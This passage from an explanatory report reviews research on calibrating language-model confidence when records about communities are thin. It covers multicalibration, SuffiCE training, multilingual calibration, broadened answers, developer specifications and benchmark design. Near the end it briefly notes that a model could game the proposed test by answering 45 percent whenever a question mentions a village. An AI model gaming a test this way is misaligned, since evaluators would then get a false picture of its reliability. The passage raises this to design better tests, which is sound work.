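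Multicalibration requires claims with known answers in every group, and these are scarcest where records are thin. If a test has 20 claims about a community and 9 are true, the real share of true claims about that community could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percent. Defining groups by a combination of traits, such as rural residence, religion and language, makes the samples even smaller. Grouping claims by how well sources cover the place and topic would partly avoid this shortage, since many communities could share a group.

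Group calibration is also only a minimum requirement. A model that gives every claimed custom in the village a 45 percent chance of being real may be calibrated for the village as a whole, but its estimates don't distinguish real customs from invented ones.

### Confidence that doesn't follow the evidence

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see how often it gives the same answer. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) tested whether this agreement falls when information is missing. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small older model, questions with a paragraph containing the answer, then shortened the paragraph and finally removed it. The model answered each version ten times, and he measured its confidence as the share of those answers that matched the most common one.

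In a subset of 148 questions, chosen because the model needed the paragraph to answer them, removing the paragraph lowered accuracy from 1 to 0.05. Confidence, measured by agreement, fell only from 1 to 0.52, which was much too small a drop.

A second measure, entropy, increases as the answers spread over more alternatives. It tracked accuracy somewhat better than confidence did, though not closely. When half of each paragraph remained, entropy explained 24 percent of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, and confidence explained 19 percent.

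Neither measure can detect a mistake that a model makes consistently. On 41 of the 400 questions, the model answered correctly with the paragraph but gave essentially the same wrong answer each time without it. For example, without the paragraph it took "AFC" to mean the Asian Football Confederation instead of the American Football Conference. Similarly, a model that always describes a better-known region's funerals when asked about the hill village will give consistent but wrong answers.

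### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, train a model to estimate whether it has enough evidence before it answers. Their method, SuffiCE, has four steps:

1. The researchers take a question with a known answer and make several versions, each with a different part of the evidence.
2. The model answers every version ten times, and the share of correct answers becomes the target for that version.
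3. A prompt asks the model to choose between answering now and seeking more information. Software reads the probability that the model gives to answering now, which serves as its confidence.
4. Training adjusts the model until this probability matches the target.

The tests of SuffiCE used four models, two sets of medical cases, and a set of questions that each require three facts from Wikipedia. In some of these questions, each fact is needed to look up the next. When Qwen3.5-9B had the first two facts but not the last, it answered correctly only 6 percent of the time. Its confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 afterwards.

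In one test case, a model had to diagnose a newborn with a blocked bowel. Given the history and an X-ray, it was right in 4 of 10 attempts. Its confidence on this evidence was 0.99 before training and 0.51 after. When the trained model also received the biopsy that settled the diagnosis, its confidence rose to 0.97.

Across all models and datasets, SuffiCE lowered the researchers' version of the Brier score by 20 to 60 percent. Their version compares a model's confidence with the share of its ten attempts that were correct, while the usual score compares it with whether each answer was right. A model that is right half the time and states 50 percent confidence scores 0 on their version and 0.25 on the usual one. The percentage reductions therefore look larger than they would with the usual score.

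Simply rescaling the untrained model's confidence achieves much of this gain. For Qwen3.5-9B on the Wikipedia questions, rescaling cut the score from 0.197 to 0.099, while SuffiCE cut it to 0.078. Rescaling did much less than SuffiCE to make confidence rise and fall with the evidence. The correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success was 0.36 for the untrained model, 0.39 after rescaling and 0.67 with SuffiCE.

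Li and colleagues prove why the average score can hide this. They split the squared error into the error in a question's average confidence and the error in how confidence changes between versions of that question. A model that always gives a question's average success rate is calibrated, but its confidence does not change with the evidence in each version. The model that gives 9 percent for both the town and the village has the same fault.

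Developers could adapt the method to customs by taking ones that the town's newspaper reported, hiding the newspaper, and training the model to be less confident without it. But training needs known answers, so researchers have to create the gaps themselves, and these may not resemble real ones. The missing step in a three-step question is also visible from the text, whereas nothing in the district officer's ten pages shows that he missed the funerals. CROWN-QA showed that small models often fail to detect that a source is partial unless its text makes this explicit.

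### Confidence in smaller languages

Calibration tends to be worse in languages with less training text. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as expected calibration error. In four sets of results, the gap was 27 to 39 percentage points for low-resource languages and 17 to 30 points for high-resource ones.

Later training can widen such gaps. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, studied models trained to follow instructions using examples in well-resourced languages. On two tests, covering 29 and 42 languages, this training could make models much more confident in low-resource languages while improving accuracy little or not at all. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than fully certain of each correct answer, kept models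 better calibrated in all the languages without needing extra examples in the low-resource ones.

Having models reason in English may be an even simpler remedy. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages. When models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the estimates improved substantially, and the gap with high-resource languages closed. They conclude that the models mostly understood the questions and that the problem was generating text in those languages.

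Studies disagree about whether developers should trust a model's stated confidence. Alfarano and colleagues found that stated confidence worked best for larger models and internal probabilities worked best for smaller ones. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* reports that internal probabilities were the best calibrated, and that calibration worsened when models put their uncertainty into words. The studies used different models and questions, so developers would have to test both methods on the model they are using.

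Better calibration across languages doesn't guarantee better calibration about communities. Multilingual tests often translate English questions. *Shared Doubt* (2026), for instance, studies whether confidence estimates carry over between languages using Global-MMLU, which derives from an English exam benchmark. A model that is well calibrated on physics questions in Swahili may still be overconfident about a village's funeral customs, in Swahili or in English.

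### Giving a less specific answer

A model can also express uncertainty by making a broader claim. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme had Llama 3 8B answer each question 100 times. Software grouped answers with the same meaning, then built larger sets by adding similar groups to the most common one. GPT-4o wrote a statement covering each larger set. The researchers then used questions with known answers to work out how broad the statements should be so that the error rate would very probably stay below a chosen limit.

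The first answer given for the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman was Kyiv, which was wrong. A broader answer, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong, but dropping "central or eastern" made it correct. With enough broadening, a small model made fewer false statements than GPT-4o on a hard quiz, although GPT-4o had helped by writing the broader versions.

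If the model's guesses about what the village's families bury with their dead include grain, seeds and bread, it can be useful to give a broader answer, such as that they may bury food. But if all 100 guesses come from a neighbouring region's customs, the broader answer may still be false.

The guarantee also holds only on average, across questions like those used to set the limit. A method that is right 90 percent of the time overall could be right on 95 percent of 900 questions about well-documented places but only 45 percent of 100 questions about thinly documented ones. Developers would need to set and check the limit separately for each group.

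### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asks them to mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

This order is sensible, but it doesn't settle when to hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. For a village claim that is false with probability 0.55, a confident "no" earns 2.2 points on average and a hedged "no" earns 2.1, so the model should sound certain. If a confident wrong answer loses 10 points instead, the confident "no" averages −2.3 points and the hedged "no" still earns 2.1. For a town claim that is false with probability 0.95, the confident "no" is still better under this penalty,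 at 3.3 points to 2.9. The right behaviour in both places depends on a heavy penalty for confident mistakes.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have and lists calibration as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even where this conflicts with the positions of official bodies. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

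### Objections to hedging

One objection is that caveats make answers useless. In a German evaluation, *Evidence-based health information from the users’ perspective*, some readers responded to weak evidence with confusion or mistrust, and one patient wrote that the assessment had no value at all. In two large randomised experiments, described in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, people who read that the evidence for a claim about eye protection and COVID-19 was of low quality trusted the claim less and were less willing to wear eye protection.

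Such a warning is partly meant to lower trust in a weakly supported claim. It becomes harmful if people then reject an easy precaution that was worth taking anyway. Ulmer and colleagues also cite research in which confident speakers persuaded people at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged held up better. The objection is strongest against caveats that come without an estimate or appear in every answer. For example, a warning about thin records would only distract someone who asks what the Catholic Church teaches about the bread and wine at Mass.

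Another objection is that saying "my finding nothing tells you little" makes false claims seem more credible. Suppose a neighbour spreads a rumour that the villagers poison travellers, and the model finds nothing about it. If the model replies that the records are thin, the rumour might seem to have a fair chance of being true. But the rumour was very improbable to begin with, and an empty search doesn't change that. The model should say that the accusation is very unlikely, that it found no support for it, and that people often invent such stories about their neighbours.

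When a village's healing practices are thinly documented, a model should be uncertain about which herbs people there use, but it should still take into account laboratory tests showing that one of those herbs is poisonous.

Caveats can also patronise communities. "Little is known about these people's customs" is false, because the people know a great deal about them. "I found few sources on their customs" is more accurate because it describes a gap in the model's sources. A model shouldn't hedge merely because a question mentions a village or a minority religion, since some villages have excellent archives. It also shouldn't assume that a community wants strangers' questions. If a local association in the hill village has chosen to answer such questions, the model could suggest it.

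### A test for both kinds of mistake

Many tests give a point for each correct "yes" or "no" and nothing for "unknown". On the 1,000 claims above, a model that always answered "no" would score 91 percent. It would answer 95 percent of the well-documented claims and 55 percent of the others correctly, without judging any record.

A better test would start with interviews like those that would measure what the web leaves out. These interviews would confirm some customs and rule out others. The model would search for each custom itself, then give a probability and a written answer. The examiner would calculate one Brier score for the confirmed customs and another for those ruled out, then average the two scores so that the smaller group counts as much as the larger.

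| What the model says after an empty search | Well documented | Thinly documented | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 45%, according to the group | 0.048 | 0.248 | 0.148 |
| 9% every time | 0.049 | 0.377 | 0.213 |
| 5% every time | 0.048 | 0.408 | 0.228 |
| 45% every time | 0.208 | 0.248 | 0.228 |

Always saying 5 percent is the probabilistic version of over-closure, and always saying 45 percent is needless hedging, but both raise the average by the same amount. If every claim counted equally instead, always saying 5 percent would score 0.084, close to the best possible 0.068, while always saying 45 percent would score 0.212. A developer using that score would push the model towards overconfidence about the village.

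A model could pass the test by answering 45 percent whenever a question contains the word "village". Testers should therefore include villages with good archives and towns whose newspapers have closed. They should also pose some questions twice, once with the newspaper archive available and once without it, to check that the model's confidence changes with the available evidence. Including a few malicious rumours would help them check whether the model assigns about 50 percent to every undocumented claim.

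The written answers need a separate check, because a model could give the right probability and still write "there is no evidence". Readers, including speakers of the languages concerned, would see only the text and estimate how likely the custom is. The wording makes the custom seem too unlikely if the model's figure is 45 percent and readers estimate 10 percent, and it hedges too much if the model's figure for the town is 5 percent and readers estimate 40 percent.
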